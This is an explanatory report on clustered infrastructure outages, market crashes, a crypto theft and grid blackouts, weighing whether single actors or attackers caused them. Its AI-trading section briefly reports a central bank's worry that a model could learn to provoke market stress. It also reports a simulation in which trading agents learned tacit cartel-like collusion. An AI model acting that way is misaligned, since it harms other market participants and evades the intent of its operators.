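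For everyone outside Microsoft, this was a common-cause failure. Hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations and went back to paper records, but the fault did not spread from one hospital to another. The outage also affected the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on Microsoft too. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

Reversing the most recent change did not help, because the defect had been there for months. Engineers had to disconnect servers in batches, install a fix and restart them. The Indian Express' *Microsoft outage* reports that Microsoft attributed the extra load to the loss of servers, not to malicious activity or a rise in user traffic. The source of the load matters because flooding a service with traffic is a common form of attack.

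### The nationwide flight stop of 13 November 2026

The next afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures across the country. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start of the technical problem at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) puts it at 3:36 p.m. and the order to halt departures at 3:54 p.m., 18 minutes later. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., about four hours and 20 minutes after the order.

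L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the FAA's network, reported on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre on one line had made this worse. This caused a "flooding" of messages that overwhelmed the network.

In MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, officials say that work at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, seemed to set off trouble in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment three weeks earlier. The network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and older equipment became unstable. That rate, 200 to 250 attempts a second, is about 1% of what the fastest machine in the Slammer outbreak sent, but it was enough to disturb radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. L3Harris blocked both sites, which stabilised the network, and the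 FAA disabled the broadcasting function on the routers responsible and on about 60 similar ones.

As with Microsoft's defect, the failure followed a long run of success. Technicians had installed the same devices in the FAA's network at least 68 times without trouble, according to WHDH's *FAA leader to face Congress*.

The companies disagree about whose equipment was at fault. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a router from Juniper Networks, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) owns. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes HPE's reply that its device performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail". HPE also said it did not make the router for which L3Harris has requested a software change. The dispute is weak evidence against sabotage, because L3Harris and HPE would both be better off if an attacker had caused the failure, yet both have explained it without one.

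Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said that evening that there had been "no cyberattack" and no connection with the Microsoft outage (The Watchers, *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage*, 2026). He spoke before the investigation, but Duffy also reported no sign of an attack two days later. Some people also suspected AI, because the FAA had just begun to introduce an AI-assisted tool called SMART. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied that SMART had played any part, according to *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026). The company has an interest in denying this, but L3Harris's explanation does not involve the tool either.

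Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, by the FAA's count, though not all because of the halt. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days. The decision to stop flights caused much of this disruption. It worked like a circuit breaker (a rule or device that automatically halts activity when a limit is crossed), except that people operated it. The FAA accepted disruption that was certain to be large rather than send more aircraft into airspace where controllers could not rely on their radar and radios.

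### One bank's fault that looked like four

On Monday 16 November, customers of several large US banks complained that they could not use their accounts or make payments. The evidence points to a fault at one of the banks, Chase (part of JPMorgan Chase), although viral posts claimed that it and three others had gone down at once.

Chase blamed a software bug in its on-premises hardware systems. IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* reports that the trouble began that morning and that by about 6:30 p.m. Eastern time the bank said transactions were going through normally. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, citing Fox Business, reports that an FBI official traced the fault to a software release Chase had put out earlier that day. Chase found no sign of an attack. It has not said which systems failed or how many customers were affected, and nobody has produced evidence that AI was involved.

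IBTimes UK's *Chase Bank Outage* explains how one fault could look like separate faults at four banks. Much of the reporting drew on Downdetector, a website that counts user complaints and cannot confirm that a company's systems have failed. By 2 p.m. it showed more than 4,700 complaints about Chase, about 2,000 about Bank of America, and more than 1,000 each about Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank. Americans often pay each other through Zelle, a network that several banks own. If a Wells Fargo customer sent money to a Chase customer that day, the delay appeared in the Wells Fargo app.

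The other banks' statements mostly fit this explanation. U.S. Bank said its own systems were not directly affected, though some Zelle payments might arrive late (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). PNC and Capital One also denied direct problems, and Bank of America said its Zelle payments ran normally. Wells Fargo's situation is less clear, because two broadcasters reported a notice on its website that online banking was unavailable, while the bank said only that it was looking into customers' reports.

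### The compromise of Optimizely

One event that Monday really was an attack. Optimizely sells a service that lets companies test different versions of their web pages. Each customer's site loads code from Optimizely, which then runs in every visitor's browser. An attacker found a flaw in how Optimizely set up new accounts and used it to add malicious code to some customers' projects.

Report URI, a firm that monitors such code, first saw the malicious version at 04:21 UTC and found the last infected file clean at 23:11 UTC, nearly 19 hours later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Optimizely Says Attacker Used A Signup Flaw To Inject Malware*. The firm examined 1,611 of Optimizely's files and found the malicious code in 188, which belonged to 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom. The true number is probably higher, because Report URI did not see every customer's file.

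The code tried to steal payment card details and redirect cryptocurrency payments, and also targeted older iPhones and iPads. It seems to have earned little despite its reach. The attacker's accounts had received about $7,040 by that evening, although Report URI could not tell how many cards or devices the code had compromised. KrebsOnSecurity's *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites* (2026) reports that the attacker rebuilt the code 26 times during the day. Computer Crime Research Center's *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026) adds that some sites were reinfected after a first clean-up, so the attacker was still active while defenders were working.

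Optimizely blocked the route, removed the code and reset access to the affected accounts. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches many victims through a supplier they all trust, and the infected websites did not infect one another. It required one flaw at one supplier, which supports the claim that a few people can reach a great many victims. There is no public evidence that AI was involved. The twenty-six versions in a day might suggest automation, but a person with ordinary tools could also have produced them.

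### What would show that the events were connected

People understandably suspected a link, because on the day of the flight stop the FBI had warned of criminals using AI to run intrusions, and a rumour was already spreading that a "Great Blackout" would strike on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *Is Chase Bank Down?* traces the rumour partly to an episode of *The Simpsons* and finds nothing to connect it with the banks' problems.

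Three kinds of evidence can test a suspicion that failures are linked: a shared component, a shared intruder, or a sequence in which one failure made the next possible.

| Event | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | What failed | Known intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 Nov, 16:20 | 13 Nov, 16:10 (main outage) | Microsoft's own gateway servers | None |
| US flight stop | 13 Nov, about 20:30 | 14 Nov, 01:15 | Routers in the FAA's network | None |
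| Chase | 16 Nov, morning in the US | 16 Nov, about 23:30 | Software in the bank's own systems | None |
| Optimizely | 16 Nov, 04:21 (first seen) | 16 Nov, 23:11 | Account set-up in a web service | Yes |

In the CrowdStrike failure, airlines, hospitals and banks went down within the same 78 minutes, and every crashed machine had received the same file. No shared component like that has come to light for the November outages. Microsoft says its defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in standard Windows, so it could not have affected the FAA or Chase through their own Windows machines. The case against a shared cause is weakest for Chase, which has disclosed very little about what failed.

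To show that these networks had the same intruder, investigators would need to find the same stolen credentials, tools or attack servers in more than one of them. Grafana Labs had that sort of evidence in May, when it traced its break-in to a credential that the TanStack worm had stolen days before. In November, only Optimizely found an intruder. *Chase Bank customers may be affected after hackers access marketing data* (Boggs, 2026) reports that hackers also got into some of Chase's customer marketing data, but that the bank said the breach had nothing to do with the outage. The bank is the only source for that claim, and it has a motive to blame a bug rather than a break-in.

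The timing doesn't suggest that one event caused another either. The FAA's trouble began more than four hours after Microsoft's main outage ended, during scheduled work on a telephone line that was about to be discontinued. Optimizely's compromise began before the trouble at Chase, but code that runs in a visitor's browser would not normally slow down a bank's internal systems. Coincidences are also easy to find after the fact. For example, Chase announced it was back to normal about 20 minutes after the last infected Optimizely file was clean, almost certainly by chance.

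The ordinary explanations account for what happened. The public evidence can't rule out that a very capable saboteur planted Microsoft's defect in July and disguised everything else as accidents, but the saboteur would have needed access to three unrelated organisations.

Outages can also be linked more loosely, when separate organisations make mistakes under the same pressure. The Greek news site enikos.gr, drawing on the *Washington Post*, found no evidence that the November outages were attacks or were connected. It speculated that because AI now finds security flaws faster, organisations may be rushing out repairs and breaking their own systems. This is plausible in general but fits the November outages poorly. The FAA's contractor was replacing an old telephone line, and Microsoft's change had been in place since July. Chase's release could fit if it was an urgent security repair, which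 the bank could confirm or rule out by saying what the release was for.

### How surprising is a bad month?

Even unconnected events sometimes come in clusters. Suppose, as an invented example, that large outages happen independently at an average of three a month. The number in any month then follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k outages is

P(k) = e^(−3) × 3^k / k!

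Adding this up for k from 0 to 7 gives about 98.8%, so the chance of eight or more outages in a given month is about 1.2%. The chance of at least one such month is 1 − 0.988^12, or about 13%, in a year and about 51% over five years, so a single such month isn't strong evidence of anything beyond chance.

The same applies to shorter clusters. The chance of four or more outages in a particular five-day period is only about 0.2%, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the 73 consecutive five-day periods in a year is about 12%. The chance is higher still if the five days can start on any date, and people notice clusters whenever they start.

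The calculation makes three doubtful assumptions: that the average never changes, that no outage makes another more likely, and that "large outage" was defined before anyone looked at the month in question. Companies change their systems more at some times of year than others, and heavy seasonal traffic can expose hidden defects in several places at once. Many organisations share suppliers, so one outage can lead to others. After a famous outage, journalists report smaller ones they would otherwise have ignored. United Airlines had a system failure on the same Monday as Chase, and it got more attention than it would have in a quiet week.

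If the long-run average in the example stays at three outages a month, but a random half of the months average 1.5 and the other half 4.5, the chance of eight or more outages in a month rises from 1.2% to about 4.3%. The chance of at least one such month in a year rises from 13% to about 41%. No outage in this version causes another, and nobody causes them deliberately. Some months have more outages for ordinary reasons, such as a rush to finish work before the holidays.

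## Market shocks set off by one actor

When Microsoft's gateway servers failed in November 2026, their traffic moved to the servers that still worked. Traders can similarly pass unwanted contracts to other traders, and their programs do it in milliseconds. One person or firm can also harm people it never trades with, because moving a price changes the value of what everyone else holds.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

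On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell by more than 5% in five minutes and recovered nearly all of it in the next 90 seconds, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Times below are local to New York.

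Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt, and many traders had withdrawn their offers to buy. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, so selling it protects a fund against a fall in share prices. The company used a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000.

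High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts the fund sold. These firms use programs that buy and sell constantly but try to hold very little at any time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko and colleagues, counted only 16 of them and 179 other intermediaries among the 15,422 traders active in the contract that day. From 2:41 through 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, so they were competing with the fund for the same few buyers. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes.

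From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 E-Mini contracts, about half of the total, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves. The price fell another 1.7% in these 15 seconds, roughly nine times as fast as in the previous four minutes. The remaining offers to buy E-Minis came to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

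This passing around also affected the fund's program, because its sales depended on trading volume. If each contract it sold led to r trades in the following minute, the program would then sell another 0.09r contracts. With r at 5, this feedback would eventually raise its sales by about 80%. With r above about 11, its sales would keep growing until it had nothing left to sell. The regulators did not estimate r, but their description of the last few seconds suggests that a contract could change hands many times.

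At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the futures exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter new orders. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, but by then there were enough buyers to absorb the sales.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could check for bad data. As these programs stopped, buyers disappeared from one share after another. Some sell orders were then matched with placeholder offers to buy at one cent, which nobody had expected to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

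People still disagree about how much blame the fund deserves. CME pointed out that the sale was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in the contract, although CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit." An equally large sale had not caused a crash before, so a nervous market and a badly designed selling program probably both mattered. The fund company was trying to protect itself, and nothing suggests that it wanted a crash.

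### Navinder Sarao's part

In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash from his parents' house in west London, where he traded E-Minis on his own account. If they were right, one man with a home computer helped cut the paper value of US companies by close to $1 trillion.

Prosecutors alleged that Sarao had been spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. His program kept large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling, which would tend to push the price down. According to the CFTC's complaint, these orders totalled $170 million to $200 million for much of 6 May, between 20% and 29% of all visible sell orders. He made about $880,000 that day.

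Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison plus a year of home confinement. He admitted manipulating prices, but his plea did not establish how much he contributed to the crash.

The evidence that he caused the crash is fairly weak. He switched the program off at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and had used it on many other days without a crash. The official 2010 report explained the event without mentioning him, as did Kirilenko and colleagues. Academics who later analysed the entire order book, millisecond by millisecond, thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it, and found the regulators' original explanation more convincing. The evidence supports little more than the possibility that his orders discouraged some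 buyers in the two hours before the large sale began and left the market slightly weaker, which would make him one contributor among several.

### The false Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers posted on the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% in roughly three minutes, erasing some $136 billion in market value. AP staff quickly said the report was false, and prices fully recovered within a few more minutes.

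The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged two alleged members over a series of attacks that included this one.

The hackers did not need money, a brokerage account or access to any exchange. Some trading firms run programs that scan news and social media for alarming words and sell before a person has read the message. Other programs sell when prices fall. The speed of the drop suggests that programs did much of the selling, though people can also sell within a minute. The tweet is better evidence than the flash crash that a few hostile people can move a whole market, because the trigger was deliberate and nothing else that day explains the fall. The hackers also had no control over how far the market fell.

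### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A very fast failure can stay mostly with one firm, as it did at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight's software sent millions of unintended orders to the market within 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) explains how this happened.

Knight had installed new code on its eight order-routing servers over several days, but a technician missed one, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old program on, so customer orders reactivated it. Knight had since moved the code that counted completed trades, so the old program no longer stopped when it had filled an order. It produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

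Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. After it opened, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made those faulty too. Knight had no automatic limit on its total exposure to stop the orders, and no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and came to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a rival the next year. During the error, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks as their prices moved by over 10%. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) describes brief turmoil in more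 than 100 stocks. But Knight was buying some shares and selling others, so it did not push the whole market in one direction. Much of the money it lost went to whoever was on the other side of its trades.

| Event | Trigger | Time | Sum involved | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | One fund's automated sale in a nervous market | About 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the low | Close to $1 trillion in paper value | A five-second pause, then returning buyers |
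| AP tweet, 2013 | A few hackers | About 3 minutes to the low | $136 billion in paper value | A correction by AP |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One firm's mistake | 45 minutes | $460 million in actual losses | Knight stopped sending orders |

### Why prices came back

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and nothing had happened to change those profits in the shocks of 2010 and 2013. The market price is only what the latest buyer paid, so when few offers to buy remain, a modest sale can lower it a lot. Once other traders have checked that the drop wasn't caused by a real event, such as a factory fire or an injury to the president, they see the low price as a bargain, and their buying pushes it back up.

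The exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades of the May 2010 crash, so an investor whose automatic order had sold a share at 40% below its earlier price had to accept the loss. Investors' confidence also recovered more slowly than prices. According to a brokerage figure cited by Kiplinger, investors withdrew nearly $57 billion from US stock funds between the crash and the end of August, though they would have withdrawn some of that anyway because of worries about Europe.

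A price shock can do lasting damage when people have borrowed to invest. A trader who puts up $10 of their own money and borrows $90 loses the whole $10 if the price falls by 10%. Before that happens, the lender usually sells the holding automatically, and that sale lowers the price for the next borrower. Suppose every 1% fall forces enough selling to cause a further fall of a%, with a below 1. An initial fall of x then grows to

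x / (1 − a)

If *a* is 0.5, the total fall is twice the initial fall, and if *a* is 0.9, it is ten times the initial fall. If *a* reaches 1, the selling continues until the borrowers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

One person's social media post also set off a cryptocurrency crash on 10 October 2025. Unlike the AP hackers, President Trump was announcing an actual change of policy, a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a record $19 billion of positions built with borrowed money disappeared in a day. *Crypto's biggest crash yet wasn't a failure, but proof the system works* (Bebnev, 2025) reports that many smaller coins lost more than half their value, and that buyers vanished from Binance, the largest exchange, for two minutes. Bebnev nonetheless thought the crash left the market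 healthier, because it removed a lot of borrowing and no large fund failed.

### How circuit breakers work

In a fast market, a circuit breaker gives traders time to find out whether the news is true, repair their programs and put in new offers to buy. In terms of the growth model, it stops the spread while the response catches up.

US exchanges had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading. The Dow was down about 9% at its worst on 6 May, so the market-wide breaker was not triggered. One futures exchange had a rule that helped, but it covered only that exchange's own contracts.

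Within weeks, the exchanges proposed a circuit breaker for individual shares, which the chair of the SEC described to Congress that May. It stopped trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Since 2013, a newer version has blocked trades outside a band around the share's recent average price and paused trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The thresholds for halting the whole market are also lower now. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next morning.

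Regulators also banned the one-cent placeholder offers and set clearer rules for cancelling absurd trades. A new rule required brokers to have automatic limits on faulty orders, but Knight still lacked the required limits in August 2012, more than a year after the rule took effect.

Circuit breakers have drawbacks. If traders expect a halt, they may hurry to sell before it. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 that closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It did so twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities dropped the scheme. In New York on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth. A pause also doesn't remove the bad news that led people to sell. The US market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in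 March 2020 as the pandemic spread, and prices kept falling for days afterwards.

### AI in trading

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Central banks worry that newer AI models could make a similar event larger or faster. In *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee argued that if many firms rely on the same few models, or on models trained on similar data, they may take similar positions and all sell at the same time. The committee also said a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending this.

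The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, listed AI models behaving alike as a risk in 2024. Its October 2025 report found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data, for instance on how many firms depend on the same supplier. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and other authorities for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests designed around AI.

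None of these warnings reports a crash that AI models caused. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of British financial firms used AI, but only 2% of those uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The autonomous share has probably grown since.

There is better evidence that it is dangerous for many funds to use similar strategies, even without modern AI. In August 2007, many funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily over the same few days while the wider market barely moved. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one or more funds had probably sold in a hurry, lowering the prices of shares that other funds also held and forcing those funds to sell too.

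Experiments with AI traders give mixed results. In a study published in 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve replaced people with language models in a classic test of herding. Each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then decides. The models copied others less than people do and relied more on their own clue, which would tend to calm a market. But instructions that pushed them harder towards profit could make them follow the crowd.

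A simulation by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) is less reassuring. Its trading programs learned by trial and error to trade less aggressively against each other, as a cartel would, although they could not communicate. This raised their profits and made prices less informative. Neither experiment tested the central banks' main concern, a sudden fall in a market full of copies of one model. The models in the herding test received different clues. Thousands of copies reading the same false headline would all have the same clue, so I would expect them to behave more alike.

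### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the largest theft of its kind on record. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* reports that the theft took 20 minutes. That is more than $300 million a minute, about 30 times as fast as Knight lost money. NDTV Profit's *Binance Hack* lists a last, much smaller transfer nearly four hours after the first ones.

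The attackers prepared for months. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), a Binance engineer installed a tampered program in June. Binance noticed and replaced the engineer's computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold customers' coins. In September they lured another employee into a fake job interview and infected his computer. On 20 October, nine days before the theft, they used that computer and one of Binance's AI tools to take over the machines of two more engineers.

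The AI tool's role is hard to judge because Binance's report does not say what the tool was or how the attackers used it, as HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* points out. The tool may have done something difficult for them, or it may only have had access that any other internal program could have had. Joshua Saxe, a security executive, told Yaffe-Bellany and Volz in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era* that North Korea had people who could have done this before AI, but that many more groups can now attempt such thefts.

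On 31 October, the FBI blamed the theft on North Korea, specifically a group called TraderTraitor, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Two firms that trace cryptocurrency had reached the same conclusion within a day of the theft. North Korea denies it. Experts told The Straits Times that the group may have only about a dozen members, but a state trains and protects them, as Russia trained and protected the officers charged over NotPetya.

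Part of the money was recoverable because some digital coins have an issuer who can block them. Tether, Circle and other companies helped freeze close to $3 billion within the first day. Another $2.4 billion was soon beyond any issuer's reach, according to the tracing firm TRM Labs. Ekonomist's *FBI'dan Binance operasyonu* reports that the FBI later said it had seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen assets.

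The theft affected prices only modestly. Bitcoin fell 3.5% in the next four hours, according to The Block's *Binance*, which is favourable to the exchange. After a week it was down 5.9%, but the S&P 500 had also fallen 4.7%, so much of Bitcoin's fall probably had other causes. Nairametrics' *Bitcoin drops below $77,000 as $6 billion Binance hack rattles crypto market* (2026) reports that about $1.3 billion of bets on rising prices ended in forced sales over 24 hours, about a fifteenth of the total in October 2025. Offers to trade Bitcoin near the market price on Binance fell by more than a third. One trading firm's head of research told Ghosh and Shukla, in *Bitcoin's resilience after Binance hack masks lingering market jitters*, that buyers returned within hours, though The Block's figures show a full recovery took until 2 November.

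Other exchanges seem to have escaped serious trouble. Bitcoin's price on Binance stayed within about 0.1% of its price on two large rivals, even while Binance had suspended withdrawals. The suspension lasted until 1 November and worked like a circuit breaker, preventing a rush of withdrawals on the first day. When withdrawals reopened, customers withdrew a net $3.65 billion, about 2% of Binance's assets, in nine and a half hours.

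Binance could afford to replace the stolen funds, which were about 4% of its holdings, and it promised from the start that customers would not bear the loss. When FTX, then the second-largest exchange, ran out of money in 2022, its customers had no such assurance, and Bitcoin fell 19% in three days.

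## The Iberian blackout of 2025 and attacks on physical systems

A power grid can't pause for five seconds as a stock exchange can, because power stations have to supply as much electricity as people are using at every moment. On 28 April 2025, an ordinary spring day, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed 27 seconds after the first large loss of generation, though nobody had attacked them. Hackers have attacked electricity systems several times since 2015, but none of those attacks caused a blackout nearly as large.

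### The collapse, second by second

ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, published a first chronology within two weeks of the blackout, and its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) refined it. Times below are in Spanish local time. A large power station produces around 1,000 megawatts (MW).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in southern Spain disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
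| 12:33:16 | Solar plants producing 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Solar and wind plants producing 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Protective devices cut the main lines to France and Morocco |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops carrying power and the whole system is down |

The blackout affected tens of millions of people, according to Global News' *Spain's April blackout was not due to cyberattack, new report shows* (2025). That fits the combined population of mainland Spain and Portugal, about 55 million. Operators finished restoring the main Portuguese grid at 00:22, nearly 12 hours after the collapse, and the Spanish one at about 04:00, after 15 and a half hours. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the most severe blackout on the European system in over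 20 years.

The loss of generation grew from 355 MW to about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds, which is two and a half doublings at 8 seconds each. The Slammer worm had almost the same doubling time. The match is a coincidence, and the generation was lost in only three steps, too few to establish a doubling time. But no human response could have interrupted either event.

### Why a grid can fail in seconds

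Protective devices all over a grid monitor equipment and disconnect it within a fraction of a second if the readings look dangerous. This makes sense for each piece of equipment, because a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. But the rest of the grid then has to do without whatever the disconnected equipment was providing.

The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe to spread through excess voltage, whereas in the more familiar kind each line that shuts off overloads its neighbours. Voltage is roughly like the pressure in a water pipe, and too much destroys equipment. Many power stations help to hold voltage down while they produce electricity. When some of them disconnected, the voltage rose for the others, and their own protection disconnected more of them. Each loss also left nearby power lines carrying less power, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up further.

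Spain was not short of electricity when the failures began. It had been exporting 3,800 MW to its neighbours, and the generation lost up to 12:33:18 was about 2,500 MW. The grid's last automatic defence was designed for a shortage. It cuts off some customers so that the remaining power stations can supply the rest. It worked as designed in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse, because cutting off customers does not lower the voltage.

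Spain also had equipment that could have absorbed some of the excess, but staff had to switch it on manually. About 58% of the equipment's capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of it earlier, when the voltage was too low, and could not reconnect it in time.

The operators did have time to act before the cascade started. The voltage had been varying unusually since 10:30, and power flows began to swing back and forth at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators calmed the swings, but doing so raised the voltage. According to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report* (2025), they ordered another power station to start up and help control the voltage, but it would have taken an hour and a half to start. Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible for energy, said that earlier action on the voltage could have prevented the collapse.

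Protection devices spread the failure through Spain and Portugal, but the same kind of device also stopped it at the border by cutting the lines to France. After that, only a small area on the French side lost power, very briefly, and the rest of Europe was not significantly affected.

### Why recovery took until the next morning

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. When an entire grid loses power, operators have to bring electricity in from a neighbouring grid or use one of the few plants that can start without outside help. Spain did both. It restored a line from France at 12:44 and one from Morocco at 13:04, while several of its hydroelectric plants started on their own. Portugal had two plants that could start this way, but their first attempts failed and they succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26.

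From there, operators have to rebuild the grid piece by piece, matching supply to demand in each piece as they reconnect it. Adding too many customers at once can bring it down again. The restoration in Spain took about 2,000 times as long as the collapse. It was still much quicker than the ten days of repairs after the CrowdStrike failure, because protective devices had disconnected most of the equipment before anything could damage it.

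### No attack and no AI

Spain's government had more than 75 people in six teams look for signs of a cyberattack at the grid operator, the control centres and the power stations. They found none, but they did find security gaps that could matter in future. Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge closed a separate investigation into possible sabotage. According to El Cronista, the judge ruled out any indication of computer terrorism.

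The government acknowledged that some data were contradictory and some never arrived. But ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts could explain the collapse without an attacker. They blamed a combination of poor voltage control, the earlier swings and the disconnections themselves, and did not list AI as a cause. Some plants had protective settings that did not match the rules or the grid's needs. The first transformer disconnected while the voltage on the main grid was still within its permitted range, according to figures in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

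Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any one large power station, so losing 355 MW is normally harmless. It mattered that day because of the condition the grid was already in. A saboteur who copied the first event on a normal day would probably achieve very little, but a small act could have very large effects when the grid is already vulnerable, even if the person behind it didn't understand why.

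### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

The first publicly confirmed blackout caused by hackers began on 23 December 2015, when they cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. After months of preparation, they used the companies' own control systems to switch off the power, then disabled computers to slow the repairs. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to all customers within about six hours.

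The next attack, on 17 December 2016, cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption for just over an hour. This time, software sent the commands automatically. Joe Slowik, then at the security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also hoped to damage equipment when crews restored the power, but failed because of their own mistakes. If he is right, a skilled, state-backed team put a great deal of effort into an attack that caused a shorter outage than many storms do. The US charges against six Russian officers over NotPetya also covered both these attacks.

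### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the hackers had also hit a second heat and power plant.

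The hackers reached the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. They damaged the equipment that lets the grid operator monitor and control each site remotely, and in some cases other devices too. At least part of the attack seems to have run automatically. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept producing electricity.

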